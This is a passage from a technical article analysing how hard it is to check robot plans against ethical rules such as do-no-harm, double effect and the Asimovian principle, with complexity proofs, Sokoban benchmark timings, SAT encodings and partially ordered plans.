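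Adding a fourth interlock, which passes if at least one switch is on (x or y), rules out the only combination that worked before. All 256 sub-plans of the eight-action plan end with the air off, so the harm is unavoidable and the plan is permissible. A list of three actions is enough to show that the seven-action plan is impermissible, but a proof that the eight-action plan is permissible has to cover every sub-plan. With two switches, that proof can be a few lines long, but nobody knows a way to keep it short for every plan.

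(The clauses here have two alternatives each to keep the table small. Formulas made only of such clauses have a fast solution method, which is why the proof uses three.)

### Where the hard cases lie

In this example the air is off before the robot does anything, and the proof also starts with the harm already present. It has to, because one extra run, in which the robot does nothing, is enough to decide every other case. If the harm is absent from that run, then leaving out the whole plan avoids it, and the plan fails. The workshop plan fails this way because without the robot, nobody fills the bath and the cleaner stays well, so an inspector doesn't need to check the other 14 sub-plans.

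The difficult harms are those that would also have occurred if the agent had done nothing. For these, the checker has to decide whether the agent could have prevented the harm by carrying out only part of the plan. Suppose, as an everyday example, that a robot locks a fire door at time 1 and sounds the alarm at time 2. A fire at time 3 kills a man asleep in the building unless the alarm has woken him and the door is unlocked. He dies whether the robot carries out its plan or does nothing, but he would have escaped if the robot had sounded the alarm without locking the door.

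Benninger attributes the difficulty partly to the delayed consequences of actions. That is right if "delayed" means that the effect of an early step depends on later ones. For example, turning on a switch matters only when the interlock tests run. The problem is hard even without harm that occurs after the plan ends, since the proof uses no events.

The robot in the seven-action example arguably deserves little blame. The air was off when it arrived and never came on, so the robot made nobody worse off. Do-no-harm forbids the plan only because a shorter version would have been a rescue. A designer who finds this too severe could forbid only harms that would not have happened if the robot had done nothing. Checking that rule takes one extra simulation, but the rule would also permit the robot to lock the fire door or lower the beam back onto the trapped worker. Catching those cases requires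 comparing the plan with other sub-plans, and allowing every sub-plan also brings in the hard cases.

### When the harm is a means

Checking a plan against the do-no-instrumental-harm principle is also co-NP-complete. The evidence that a plan violates the principle consists of a harm, a goal fact, and a list of actions whose effects should have that harm deleted. The checker can verify this evidence by simulating the plan twice, with and without those deletions.

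Lindner and colleagues only sketch a proof of hardness. Proving it is complicated because the test deletes a single fact, the harm, wherever it appears as an effect, so that one fact must encode the truth values of all the variables. The following plan does this with ordinary actions. Here $h$ is the harm, and every variable starts false.

1. $S$ makes the goal fact $g$ true.
2. For each $i$ from 0 to $n$, $V_i$ makes $h$ true. The next action, $T_i$, makes $v_i$ true if $h$ is true, and then resets $h$ to false.
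3. $C_1$ to $C_m$ test the clauses on $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, as before.
4. $D$ makes $g$ false if $v_0$ is false and every $c_j$ is true.
5. $H$ makes $h$ true once more.

The original plan ends with both the goal and the harm, since $v_0$ is true and $D$ changes nothing. Deleting $h$ from the effects of $V_i$ leaves $v_i$ false, so the reruns together cover every assignment. The goal fails in a rerun exactly when $v_0$ is false and the other variables satisfy the formula. The harm is therefore a means to the goal exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Without the extra variable $v_0$, the original plan would fail to reach its goal whenever making every variable true satisfies the formula.

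The same plan shows that checking double effect is also co-NP-complete. Four of that principle's five conditions are quick to check, and the fifth is do-no-instrumental-harm, which is in co-NP, so the whole check is in co-NP. If $g$ is worth 2 and $h$ is worth −1, every action is neutral, the goal is good, and the final total is 1. The plan then meets the four quick conditions, so it satisfies double effect exactly when it satisfies do-no-instrumental-harm.

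### Rules that consider every possible plan

A deontological check only requires reading the list of actions, so it takes polynomial time. The utilitarian and Asimovian checks require considering much more than the plan, and both are PSPACE-complete.

We know from an earlier translation that judging a one-step plan under the utilitarian rule can be as hard as finding a plan. Polynomial memory is enough for this task. A machine that can guess would compute the value of the plan's final state, guess a better state, and then guess a route to it one action at a time, storing only the current state and the time. By Savitch's theorem, an ordinary computer can do the same without guessing, using at most the square of that memory.

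For each harm in the final state, the Asimovian check uses a planner to determine whether any sequence of actions would end without that harm. If one would, the plan fails. Each call to the planner needs only polynomial memory, and there is at most one call per variable because there are no more harms than variables.

To show that the check is also PSPACE-hard, Lindner and colleagues take any planning task with a single goal fact that is false at the start, and count the absence of the goal as a harm. Doing nothing is then impermissible exactly when some sequence of actions reaches the goal, so deciding whether it is permissible also decides whether the task has a solution. (One sentence of their proof mistakenly has "permissible" here, but the lines after it are correct.) The check is therefore PSPACE-hard even for plans with no actions.

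| Principle | Complexity of the check | Evidence that a plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | P | one bad action |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | a harm and the actions to leave out |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | a harm, a goal fact, and the actions to change |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | the same, or a breach of one of the quick conditions |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | a route to a better final state |
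| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | a harm and a route that avoids it |

The last two kinds of evidence may be exponentially long, so these rules are not known to be in co-NP. A designer can bring both checks into co-NP by limiting the length of the alternatives. If the rule considers only sequences at most twice as long as the plan, for example, any better alternative is short enough to serve as evidence. But the rule then excuses an agent that could have done better only with a sequence longer than that.

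### Comparing two plans

Many applications only require choosing between two existing plans. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, show that this can be easy even with a rich set of values. They write each value as a formula about the whole run, such as "at no time does the robot do anything dangerous", and sort the values into ranks. One plan beats another if, at the highest rank where they differ, it satisfies every value the other satisfies and at least one more. If each satisfies a value at that rank that the other violates, neither wins.

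In one example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding danger ranks highest, above avoiding annoyance. The robot also has its own aims, to arrive and to arrive without delay, and a separate setting called its "degree of morality" determines where they rank. They come last for an ordinary delivery, so the robot asks the person to move, but they rank above avoiding annoyance for an urgent one, so it uses the horn. Near the theatre it asks even when the delivery is urgent, because avoiding danger still ranks above avoiding delay.

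To compare two plans, a checker simulates both, tests each formula along each run, and goes down the ranks until the plans differ. This takes polynomial time. It also produces an explanation, because a particular value or set of values always determines the result.

Deciding whether *any* better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Grandi and colleagues prove that deciding whether some plan satisfies all the values at once is also PSPACE-complete. A robot therefore has no quick general way to tell whether it faces a true dilemma. This is a problem for any strict rule with a fallback for dilemmas, such as the Asimovian principle, because deciding when the fallback applies can be as hard as planning itself.

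The result about better plans depends on how large $k$, the maximum length of the alternatives, can be. The number one billion takes only ten digits to write, but a plan of that length has a billion entries. If $k$ can be that large compared with the rest of the input, the better plan may be too long to write down. (The published proof describes an algorithm that keeps two plans in memory, which then wouldn't fit. Tracking only the current state and the progress of each formula fixes this.) If $k$ is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the plan under review, a better plan is short evidence for a "yes", so the question is in NP.

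### What makes the check hard

Checking for avoidable harm can be easy even when a plan has a huge number of sub-plans. Suppose a task has no events, and no action has a precondition or a conditional effect. A plan of forty actions still has about a trillion sub-plans, but one pass through the plan is enough to tell whether a harm, say valve = open, was avoidable. If the valve started closed, leaving out every action avoids the harm. If some action in the plan closes the valve, keeping only that action avoids it. Otherwise the valve is open in every sub-plan. The checker doesn't need to search the sub-plans because no action changes what another one does.

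Interaction between actions doesn't make the check hard by itself either, because a single simulation is quick even when every step depends on all the steps before it. The check is hard because the rule covers exponentially many runs and the actions interact in such a way that one run's result is little guide to the others. In the seven-action plan, leaving out $V_x$ and $B$ has no effect, nor does leaving out $V_y$ and $B$, but leaving out all three turns on the air.

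The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Even an empty plan can be hard to check under the Asimovian rule, while a plan of ten thousand independent steps is easy to check under do-no-harm. The number of sub-plans can also overstate the difficulty. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a plan of 252 actions with $2^{252}$ sub-plans. But a checker that uses the plan's structure can determine that every clause test and $G$ must be kept and $B$ left out. Only the 50 $V$ actions then offer a choice, which gives about $10^{15}$ combinations. A better measure of difficulty is how many actions can change the effect of a later one in a way that matters to the harm.

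Preconditions count as interaction here, even when no effect is conditional, because leaving out one step can silently disable several later ones.

### Which actions caused the harm

An inspector who rejects a plan will probably want to know which actions were responsible. A natural answer is a *minimal* set of actions, meaning that omitting the whole set avoids the harm but omitting only part of it doesn't. In the seven-action plan, the only such set is $V_x$, $V_y$ and $B$. None of the three is responsible alone, since the air stays off if the robot omits just one of them.

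Confirming that a set works takes one extra run, but confirming that it is minimal can take many more. Suppose a harmful machine is off at the start, and a robot presses its toggle switch three times. The machine ends up off if the robot leaves out all three presses or just one, but on if it leaves out any two. The set of three is therefore not minimal, even though no set of two works, so checking only the sets with one action fewer isn't enough. The inspector must rule out every smaller subset. This is itself a question in co-NP, because a smaller subset that works proves the answer is "no".

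To decide whether an action belongs to *any* minimal set, a checker must find a suitable set that contains the action and then show that none of its proper subsets is suitable. Such questions belong to the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains both NP and co-NP and which most researchers believe is larger than either. Deciding whether an action contributed to a harm may therefore be harder than deciding whether the whole plan is permissible.

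Even this doesn't cover preemption, as when a robot smashes the furniture before a flood would have ruined it. A causal test can handle such cases by holding some facts as they actually were during the counterfactual run. Here it would hold fixed that the flood ruined nothing, which was true because the furniture was already in pieces. The furniture then survives if the robot leaves it alone. But the inspector now has to choose which facts to hold fixed as well as which actions to omit, and the wrong choice can make an action look like a cause of harm when it wasn't.

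When a team of agents divides up the check, it can miss avoidable harm. Suppose four robots share the seven-action plan. Three carry out $V_x$, $V_y$ and $B$ respectively, and the fourth runs the interlock tests and the start-up routine. Each robot checks its own actions against do-no-harm, assuming that the others will carry out theirs. The checks take 2, 2, 2 and 16 runs, and all four robots pass. The team's plan is still impermissible, because the air would have come on if none of the first three had acted.

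Somebody therefore has to check the joint plan. One method that requires less computation is to treat each robot's actions as a block, which the robot either carries out in full or drops. Four robots then need only 16 runs, however long the plan is, and in this example those runs include the one that turns on the air. The block test misses any harm that a robot could have prevented only by dropping some of its actions and keeping the rest.

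## Exact methods, shortcuts and their cost

A co-NP-complete check can still be quick for a particular plan. Someone checking a plan against do-no-harm should start with tests that take one or two simulations, and search among sub-plans only if those tests are inconclusive.

### Two runs before any search

The first run simulates the whole plan, including the wait for the last event. If the final state contains no harm, the plan passes and the check ends.

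If there is a harm, the second run covers the same period with the robot doing nothing. If the harm does not occur in this run, it was avoidable and the plan fails, as with the workshop plan. A plan needs further work only if all its harms also occur without the robot, as in the seven-action plan that ends with the air off.

### Setting aside actions that cannot matter

If no action has a precondition or a conditional effect and there are no events, one pass through the plan is enough to check whether a harm is avoidable. The last retained action that sets a variable determines its final value. A harm that is still present when the agent does nothing is therefore avoidable exactly when some action in the plan sets its variable to another value.

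Few realistic plans are this simple, but part of the test works for every plan. If a harm is present at the start, and no action in the plan and no event can change its variable, even conditionally, then no sub-plan avoids the harm.

For other plans, a backward pass can reduce the number of actions the checker needs to try leaving out. The checker starts a list of relevant variables with only the harmful one, then goes through the plan's actions and events from last to first. Whenever an action or event can set a listed variable, the checker marks it and adds every variable in its precondition and conditions to the list. An unmarked action can't affect the harm, so the checker can keep it in every run. If only 12 of 40 actions are marked, there are 4,096 sub-plans to consider instead of about a trillion.

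### Running every sub-plan

The most direct exact method simulates the remaining sub-plans one by one and stops at the first that avoids a harm. If the plan is permissible, the method has to simulate them all.

Benninger measured how much work this takes, using a modified version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. In the modified version, a cat dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes. An ordinary planner that ignored these harms solved each of the four test problems in under a hundredth of a second, but its plans, which took 5 to 8 steps, crashed the train or killed the cat. Benninger's program found permissible plans of 9 to 22 steps.

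The program ran in five configurations, each with two search heuristics and a limit of one hour. They differed mainly in how often they checked for avoidable harm during the search, but all of them checked a complete plan before accepting it. Every configuration solved the first two problems within ten seconds. The other two problems were harder:

| Configuration | Problem 3 (seconds) | Problem 4 (seconds) |
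|---|---|---|
| Check every partial plan | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| The same, stopping at the first avoidable harm | 0.25–0.32 | over 3,600 |
| Check every partial plan by carrying states forward | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Count harms in partial plans, whoever caused them | 0.17–0.21 | 744–775 |
| Check only complete plans | 0.22–0.63 | 809–851 |

Problem 4 adds an unavoidable train crash at time 1 to Problem 3. Both need a plan of 22 steps. In Problem 3 the successful plan ends without any harm, so one run is enough to approve it. In Problem 4 the final state includes the crash, which would happen even if the player did nothing, so the program had to check all 4,194,304 sub-plans.

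Rejecting plans took much less computation. The last configuration considered 4,674 complete plans in one of its runs on Problem 4. Benninger reports that it rejected the impermissible ones very quickly because it always tried the do-nothing run first. Checking partial plans as well takes far more computation. Even a search that went straight to the 22-step answer would have to run 8,388,606 sub-plans, because it would repeat the check after every step.

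The standard heuristic, which estimates the distance to the goal, helped little because it ignores harm. After the program rejected a plan that ran over the cat, the heuristic still rated as promising a nearly identical plan with one extra wait before the cat's death.

If nearly all the time on Problem 4 went into the final check, the program ran about 5,000 sub-plans a second. The next table shows the time longer plans would take at that speed and at a thousand times that speed.

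| Actions | Sub-plans | At 5,000 a second | At 5 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 3.5 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2.5 days | 3.6 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 7 years | 2.5 days |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 7,100 years | 7 years |

A thousandfold speed-up lets us handle only about ten more actions. The backward pass would have helped much more in Problem 4. Only what the player does before the train passes at time 1 can affect the crash, so a few runs would have been enough.

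### When the model hides a counterexample

Running every sub-plan is exact only if the model gives the right result for each one. Benninger describes a small case in which it doesn't. One crate stands on the railway track, and a second stands to its right, just below a goal square. The player starts one row below the crates and to their left, moves right twice, and pushes the second crate up onto the goal. The train then hits the first crate.

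Without the first move, the second would have brought the player below the first crate, and the push would have moved that crate off the track. The crash was therefore avoidable, so the plan should have failed, but the program approved it.

The error comes from Fast Downward, the planner that Benninger extended. Before the search, its translator replaces the general action "move" with a separate action for every valid combination of squares. The player's second move therefore becomes "move right from the middle square to the right-hand square". Without the first move, the player isn't on the middle square, so the simulation skips the second move and then the push. Every sub-plan ends with the crash, so the harm looks unavoidable.

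Benninger repaired the model by giving moves and pushes only a direction and using conditional effects to work out where the player and crates end up. The program then found a permissible five-step plan, but the translation time rose from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds even for this small problem, and the harder ones would have needed several hours per configuration. The slowdown isn't inherent in the repair, since another planner, which did no moral check, took about 0.008 seconds on either version. Because of the slowdown, Benninger ran the benchmark on the unrepaired model. The timings still show how slow the check is, but the "permissible" verdicts may be wrong.

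The right model depends on what the real robot would do. A robot told to move "one square right" behaves like the repaired model. A robot told to "go to the right-hand square" might be able to reach that square from anywhere, so neither model describes it. A reviewer can look for this fault by running a few sub-plans and checking whether the real robot would also have skipped each action that the simulator skipped.

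### Carrying states forward

Running sub-plans separately wastes work. If two sub-plans reach the same state after the third step, the same later actions will have the same result for both. All sub-plans are also at the same point in time after the same number of steps, because doing nothing takes as long as acting.

A checker can therefore process them together. It starts with a set containing only the starting state. For each action in turn, it works out which states follow from each state in the set, with and without the action, applies any events that are due, and merges duplicates. At the end, it looks for a state without the harm. To recover the counterexample, it stores with each new state one earlier state that led to it and whether the robot acted.

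In the seven-action example, this leaves 41 final states instead of 128. The checker can reduce the number further by dropping variables that no longer matter. For instance, no later action depends on the switches once the three interlock tests are over.

| After action | Sub-plans so far | Distinct states | Distinct states after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_x$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $V_y$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
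| $C_1$ | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| $C_2$ | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| $C_3$ | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| $G$ | 64 | 40 | 2 |
| $B$ | 128 | 41 | 2 |

The last two states are "air on" and "air off". Running every sub-plan separately requires simulating 448 actions. Merging reduces this to 86, and merging with forgetting reduces it to 36.

Merging works best when many sub-plans end up in the same situation, but it doesn't remove the worst case. A plan that sets fifty independent switches before testing any of them still produces $2^{50}$ distinct states, and the checker has to store them.

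The third configuration in Benninger's experiment carried states forward without merging duplicates, and it was slow. On Problem 1 it took 5 to 9 seconds, while the version that stopped at the first avoidable harm took about a hundredth of a second. Benninger suggested merging duplicates as a future improvement. Merging would probably help most on the unrepaired model, where leaving out one move disables many later ones, so more sub-plans end in the same state.

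### Writing the check as a formula

The hardness proof turned a formula into a plan. A checker can do the reverse, turning the search for a counterexample into a formula and giving it to a *satisfiability solver*, a program that looks for an assignment that makes a formula true. Solvers usually work out what each choice forces rather than trying assignments one by one, and many also record failed combinations of choices so that they don't repeat them.

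Number the steps from 1 to $N$, giving each event its own step after the action it follows. The formula needs two kinds of true-or-false variable. $k_i$ means that step $i$ takes place, and $x_{p,i}$ means that fact $p$ holds after step $i$. For each step, let $S_{p,i}$ stand for "step $i$ takes place and one of its effects makes $p$ true". Let $R_{p,i}$ stand for "step $i$ takes place and one of its effects gives $p$'s variable a different value". Both depend only on $k_i$ and on the facts after step $i-1$. The formula then requires the following:

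1. **Start.** $x_{p,0}$ is true for exactly the facts in the starting state.
2. **Actions.** If the robot keeps an action, its precondition holds: $k_i \rightarrow x_{q,i-1}$ for every fact $q$ in the precondition.
3. **Events.** The robot has no choice about events, so for these steps $k_i$ is true exactly when the event's precondition holds.
4. **Change.** A fact holds after a step if the step makes it true, or if it held before and the step doesn't overwrite it: $x_{p,i} \leftrightarrow S_{p,i} \lor (x_{p,i-1} \land \lnot R_{p,i})$.
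5. **Avoided harm.** At least one harm $h$ from the plan's real final state is absent at the end: $\bigvee_h \lnot x_{h,N}$.

If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, the actions to leave out are those whose $k_i$ is false, and two simulations confirm the result. If no assignment exists, the plan is permissible, and some solvers can also produce a proof of this.

With the second requirement, the formula still covers every possible result, even though the do-no-harm principle also allows sub-plans with impossible actions. The simulation replaces each impossible action with doing nothing, so leaving those actions out from the start gives exactly the same run. A checker that considers only executable sub-plans therefore reaches the same verdict, and the special rule for skipping impossible actions is not needed. Benninger had left open whether it was.

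For the seven-action plan, a solver can fix five of the seven choices without guessing, because the air is on at the end only if the robot omits $B$, keeps $G$ and passes all three interlocks, which requires keeping the three tests. If the solver then guesses that switch x is on, the first interlock requires y to be on too, and the third fails. So x must be off, and the second interlock requires y to be off. The solver thus finds the only counterexample among 128 sub-plans after one wrong guess. With the fourth interlock added, both guesses about x fail, which proves that the eight-action plan is permissible.

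### Evidence from redundant actions

The closely related problem of removing unnecessary actions from a plan gives a better idea of how such searches perform on long plans. Planners designed for speed often include actions that the goal doesn't need, and the task is to remove them while keeping the others in order. This is also a search among the subsets of a fixed plan, but the shortened plan has to reach a goal instead of avoiding a harm. Deciding whether any actions can be removed is NP-complete, and testing them one at a time can miss actions that can only be removed together. For example, if a robot picks up an irrelevant block and stacks it on another, both actions can be removed together, but removing only the first makes the second impossible, and removing only the second leaves the robot's hand full.

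*Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) uses a planner to solve this problem. At each position in the original plan, the planner can apply the action or skip it, and it looks for the combination with the lowest total action cost that still reaches the goal. The test set had 700 plans for problems from planning competitions, and some plans had thousands of actions. With 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per plan, the best version solved 689. An older method based on MaxSAT, a relative of satisfiability solving, solved 687.

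These results are relevant to approving plans as well as rejecting them. To prove that a shortened plan is the lowest-cost one possible, the program must rule out every lower-cost subset, much as a do-no-harm checker must rule out every sub-plan that avoids the harm.

The programs coped with such long plans largely because most actions could quickly be shown to be necessary. If only one action in a plan produces a goal fact, every shortened plan must contain that action. If only one action produces a precondition of a necessary action, it must be kept too, and so on backwards through the plan. On average, this test identified 58% of a plan's actions as necessary. A stronger version, which also considers what the necessary actions overwrite, raised this to 86.5%. Its running time grows at most with the square of the plan's length.

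The share of doubtful actions affected difficulty more than plan length did. In one group of problems, where a robot has to visit every cell of a grid, plans averaged about 3,000 actions, but 99.6% of those actions were provably necessary. Salerno and colleagues solved all 60. In another group, plans averaged 732 actions and the test settled only 28% of them. The best version failed on two of those 31 plans.

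The way a checker writes the formula can also make a large difference. In a variant of the grid problem where the robot has to refuel after each move, the MaxSAT method ran out of memory on every plan before it could start solving, while the apply-or-skip method solved them all. The MaxSAT method has clauses for the ways actions can supply or destroy a fact that another action needs, so in the worst case the number of clauses grows with the cube of the plan's length. The encoding in the previous subsection avoids this growth by recording the facts after each step.

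In *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026) studied how to shorten a plan that a budget cut has made too expensive. Their program chooses which actions to keep so that the plan stays within budget and achieves the most valuable goals. They proved that this problem is NP-complete too, then expressed it as linear inequalities over 0-1 variables, with one variable per action for whether to keep it. A commercial solver found the best answer for all 266 plans, the longest of which had 3,537 actions, at each of three budgets, within 30 minutes per case. A specialised planner solved between 154 and 177 of the plans, depending on the budget and on how the goals were valued.

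Their most useful improvement gives each fact a variable only at the start and at the steps where the fact can change, instead of after every step. This removed at least 86% of the variables in every group of problems and made a typical run about six times faster. The same change would also work for a do-no-harm formula.

These results may not carry over to do-no-harm. The tests included no timed events, and Salerno and colleagues left out problems with conditional effects because the MaxSAT method couldn't handle them. A competition problem may also have many goal facts, each of which can be used to show that some action is necessary, whereas a do-no-harm search has only the absence of a harm to reason from. But with fewer goals, more actions are irrelevant. When Salerno and colleagues kept only a quarter of each problem's goals, the share of actions that a simple test could discard rose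 from 0.7% to 41%.

Shortening a plan can also make it unsafe. Del Toro and colleagues point out that people who run space missions may prefer to skip tasks in a command sequence that has already passed review, because uploading a new sequence could put the mission at risk. But a shortened plan needs its own check, because it can fail do-no-harm even when the full plan passes. For example, if a plan opens a gas valve and later closes it, dropping the second action leaves the gas on.

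### What a partial check can miss

When an exact search takes too long, a checker can try only small changes to the plan. Testing every way to leave out at most two actions from a 22-step plan takes $1 + 22 + 231 = 254$ runs instead of 4,194,304, and Benninger's program would finish them in a twentieth of a second. This finds harms that depend on one or two bad steps, but it misses the fault in the seven-action plan, where the robot has to omit three actions.

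Another shortcut is to test sub-plans at random. If exactly one sub-plan of a 40-step plan avoids the harm, a million random tries have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

Random tries work much better if the counterexample depends on only a few actions. If it requires particular choices for ten actions and the others make no difference, one sub-plan in 1,024 avoids the harm, however long the plan is. About 3,000 tries then give a 95% chance of finding one. So it helps to do the backward pass first and vary only the marked actions.

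A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. If a million random sub-plans of a 40-step plan all end with the harm, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three in a million avoid it. But such a plan has about a trillion sub-plans, so over three million could still avoid the harm, and one is enough to break the rule. Anyone reporting the check should list which sub-plans the checker ran and describe the result as "no counterexample found", not "permissible".

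### Whether the worst case matters

Stenseke concludes from complexity results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He examined problems drawn from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and found that most were intractable, especially if the machine has to satisfy the ethical ideal perfectly. Faster hardware doesn't change this, because a method still needs the same number of operations. In one of his examples, a self-driving ambulance has to decide both well and quickly, and its designer may have to trade some decision quality for speed, or the reverse.

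Given enough time, an exact algorithm can check whether any finite plan in a fully known model satisfies the do-no-harm constraint. Some of the problems on Stenseke's list are harder, because no algorithm can solve them.

People who think the problem is manageable can argue that typical plans are far from the worst case and that solvers exploit their structure. In introducing complexity, Stenseke acknowledges that choosing from a salad bar is easier when the ingredients are arranged in ready-made combinations, and that theorists can study average cases as well as worst ones.

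An earlier experiment by Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, shows another way to save time. A simulated agent faced ten kinds of situation, each with several possible actions whose consequences it didn't know at first. One algorithm tried every action, then compared all the results each time it had to decide. Another tried every action, compared the results once, and stored the best action as a rule for that situation. Its decisions were just as good and took a twentieth of the time. Stenseke and Balkenius also concede that, in a real system such as a self-driving car, the time spent on ethical decisions might be trivial compared with what training and sensors require.

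Stored rules help only if the same situations recur, because a verdict on a plan holds only for that plan, starting state and set of events, and any change can reverse it. The agent in the experiment also learned by carrying out every action at least once, which Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge is reasonable only if no action is disastrous.

The results on redundant actions are stronger evidence that the check is manageable, because they come from plans with thousands of steps and a problem that is just as hard in the worst case. But those plans came from ordinary planners, which weren't designed to make plans difficult to analyse. Someone who wants to get a harmful plan approved could design one in which avoiding the harm requires a secret combination of 128 omissions, like the key to a cipher, which no known solver could be expected to find. The worst case therefore matters much more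 when the plan's author may be trying to defeat the checker.

If the checker runs out of time under do-no-harm, it can refuse the plan, because doing nothing is always permissible. It will then reject some useful plans but let no forbidden ones through. Under the Asimovian principle, refusing can itself break the rule. If a patient dies because the ambulance stayed in its garage while its route was still being checked, the failure to send it violates the principle.

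## Plans with an open order, an unknown start or uncertain outcomes

All the methods so far assume that once the checker has decided which actions to keep, a single simulation gives the result. One simulation is no longer enough if the plan leaves the order of its actions open, if nobody knows the full starting state, or if an action can have more than one outcome, because the same plan can then lead to many different runs. Even checking whether the plan reaches its goal without hurting anyone can then be hard, without considering any sub-plans.

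### Two errands, twenty orders

A *partially ordered plan* fixes the order of only some of its actions. Such plans are common when several agents work in parallel. *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* (Nebel and Bäckström, 1994) gives the example of a robot with two errands. The robot starts in a hall with some coins and an almost empty battery. One errand is to enter room A, phone its owner and return to the hall. The other is to enter room B, charge its battery and return. The plan fixes the order of the three actions within each errand but lets the two errands interleave, which leaves $6!/(3!\,3!) = 20$ possible orders.

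In this model an action has no effect if its precondition fails. A robot that is in room A when it should enter room B simply stays where it is, because it can enter room B only from the hall. Running all twenty orders gives these results:

| Result | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| Message sent and battery charged | 2 |
| Message sent, battery not charged | 9 |
| Battery charged, message not sent | 9 |
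| Neither | 0 |

The message is therefore possible but not guaranteed. The model also includes a rule that charging a full battery damages it, but no order of the steps causes this damage, since the battery starts almost empty and the plan charges it only once.

The message goes out in 11 of the 20 orders, which would give it a 55% chance of going out if every order were equally likely. The actual chance depends on what decides the order in practice, such as which errand the robot's software tends to start first.

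With larger plans, running every order soon becomes impractical. Four agents with five steps each can interleave them in $20!/(5!)^4$ ways, or about 11.7 billion. Benninger's program managed 5,000 runs a second, and at that speed running every order would take 27 days. A fifth agent raises the number to 623 trillion and the time to nearly 4,000 years.

### Why an open order makes validation hard

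Nebel and Bäckström show that validating a partially ordered plan is co-NP-complete if its actions can have conditional effects. A single order in which the plan fails is enough to prove it invalid, and simulating that order is easy.

The interlocks from the seven-action plan show why the check is hard. Suppose that for each switch, one robot turns it on and another turns it off, in no fixed order. A controller then tests the interlocks and runs a start-up routine, which this time releases gas if every interlock has passed. Each switch stays where the last robot to act on it left it, so the possible orders produce every combination of positions. The plan is safe only if no combination passes all the tests. With three alternatives per interlock, deciding this is as hard as showing that no assignment satisfies a 3-SAT formula.

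An open order doesn't move the do-no-harm check into a higher complexity class, because a counterexample is still short. It consists of one order, one harm and the actions to leave out.

Predicting a single fact can be hard even when the actions are very simple. Dean and Boddy, who formalised this kind of prediction in 1988, proved that deciding whether a fact *possibly* holds after a given event is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it *necessarily* holds is co-NP-complete. Nebel and Bäckström disproved their conjecture that both questions become easy if only one fact holds at the start and each event merely replaces one fact with another.

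Their example can also be stated as a delivery problem. A hazardous parcel is at depot v, and six vans each make one trip: v to w, v to x, w to x, w to y, x to y, and y to z. Each van takes the parcel if it is at the van's starting point and otherwise drives empty. The only constraints on the order are that the x–y van leaves before the v–x van, and the w–y van before the v–w van. The problem is to decide whether the parcel can reach z.

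The route v–x–y–z is impossible because the x–y van has already left when the parcel reaches x. The route v–w–y–z fails for the same reason. But the parcel can go through all five depots if the vans leave in the order w–y, v–w, w–x, x–y, followed by the last two in either order. It therefore reaches z in 2 of the 180 permitted orders, and someone who tried twenty orders at random would have about an 80% chance of missing both. In a larger network, the question amounts to finding a route that avoids certain pairs of roads, which is NP-complete.

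Finding a plan to get the parcel to z is easy here, since one can look for a route on the map. Nebel and Bäckström suggest that a planner could produce a tangled schedule like this one but never would. But a schedule pieced together from several companies' timetables might well be this tangled.

### Coherent plans

The vans are hard to predict because they drive even when they have nothing to carry. Nebel and Bäckström call a plan *coherent* if every action's precondition holds in every permitted order, and count only coherent plans as valid. They consider this the safe choice, because assuming that a failed action has no effect is a strong claim about the real world. For example, a robot that fails to grip a bottle and then makes a pouring movement may knock something over.

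If no action has conditional effects, a checker can test coherence in polynomial time without running any orders. For each fact $p$ that an action $a$ needs, it checks three things:

1. $p$ holds at the start, or an action that must come before $a$ makes it true.
2. No action that may come either before or after $a$ makes $p$ false.
3. If an action that must come before $a$ makes $p$ false, some action between the two makes it true again.

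The plan is coherent exactly when every precondition passes. Adding a dummy final action whose precondition is the goal checks the goal as well.

If a plan passes the test, no action fails in any order, even though the test relies on the effects of actions that might themselves fail. Suppose some order of a passing plan did contain a failed action. Every action before the first failure succeeded, so those actions had all the effects that the test relied on. The precondition of the first failed action was therefore met, which contradicts its failure.

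The plan for the robot with two errands fails the test almost immediately. The robot must be in the hall to enter room B, but entering room A, which may happen before or after that, takes it out of the hall. (This version ignores overcharging and an alternative way to pay for the call, so that each action has a single rule.) The owner can fix the plan by requiring the robot to return from room A before entering room B.

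The third condition matters in practice. Suppose two robots each open the gate around a press and then shut it. Once both have finished, the press starts if the gate is shut. The robots' steps can interleave in six ways, but the last one always shuts the gate, so the plan is valid. Nebel and Bäckström tried Dean and Boddy's fast approximate method for predicting facts on a plan with this structure. The method failed to confirm that the plan works, because it allowed for each opening undoing the other robot's shutting but did not account for the shutting that must follow.

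### When a plan fails the test

An inspector who rejects a plan may want to know whether some order of its steps would work. Nebel and Bäckström prove that deciding this is NP-complete, even without conditional effects. Checking that every order works can therefore be easier than checking whether at least one does.

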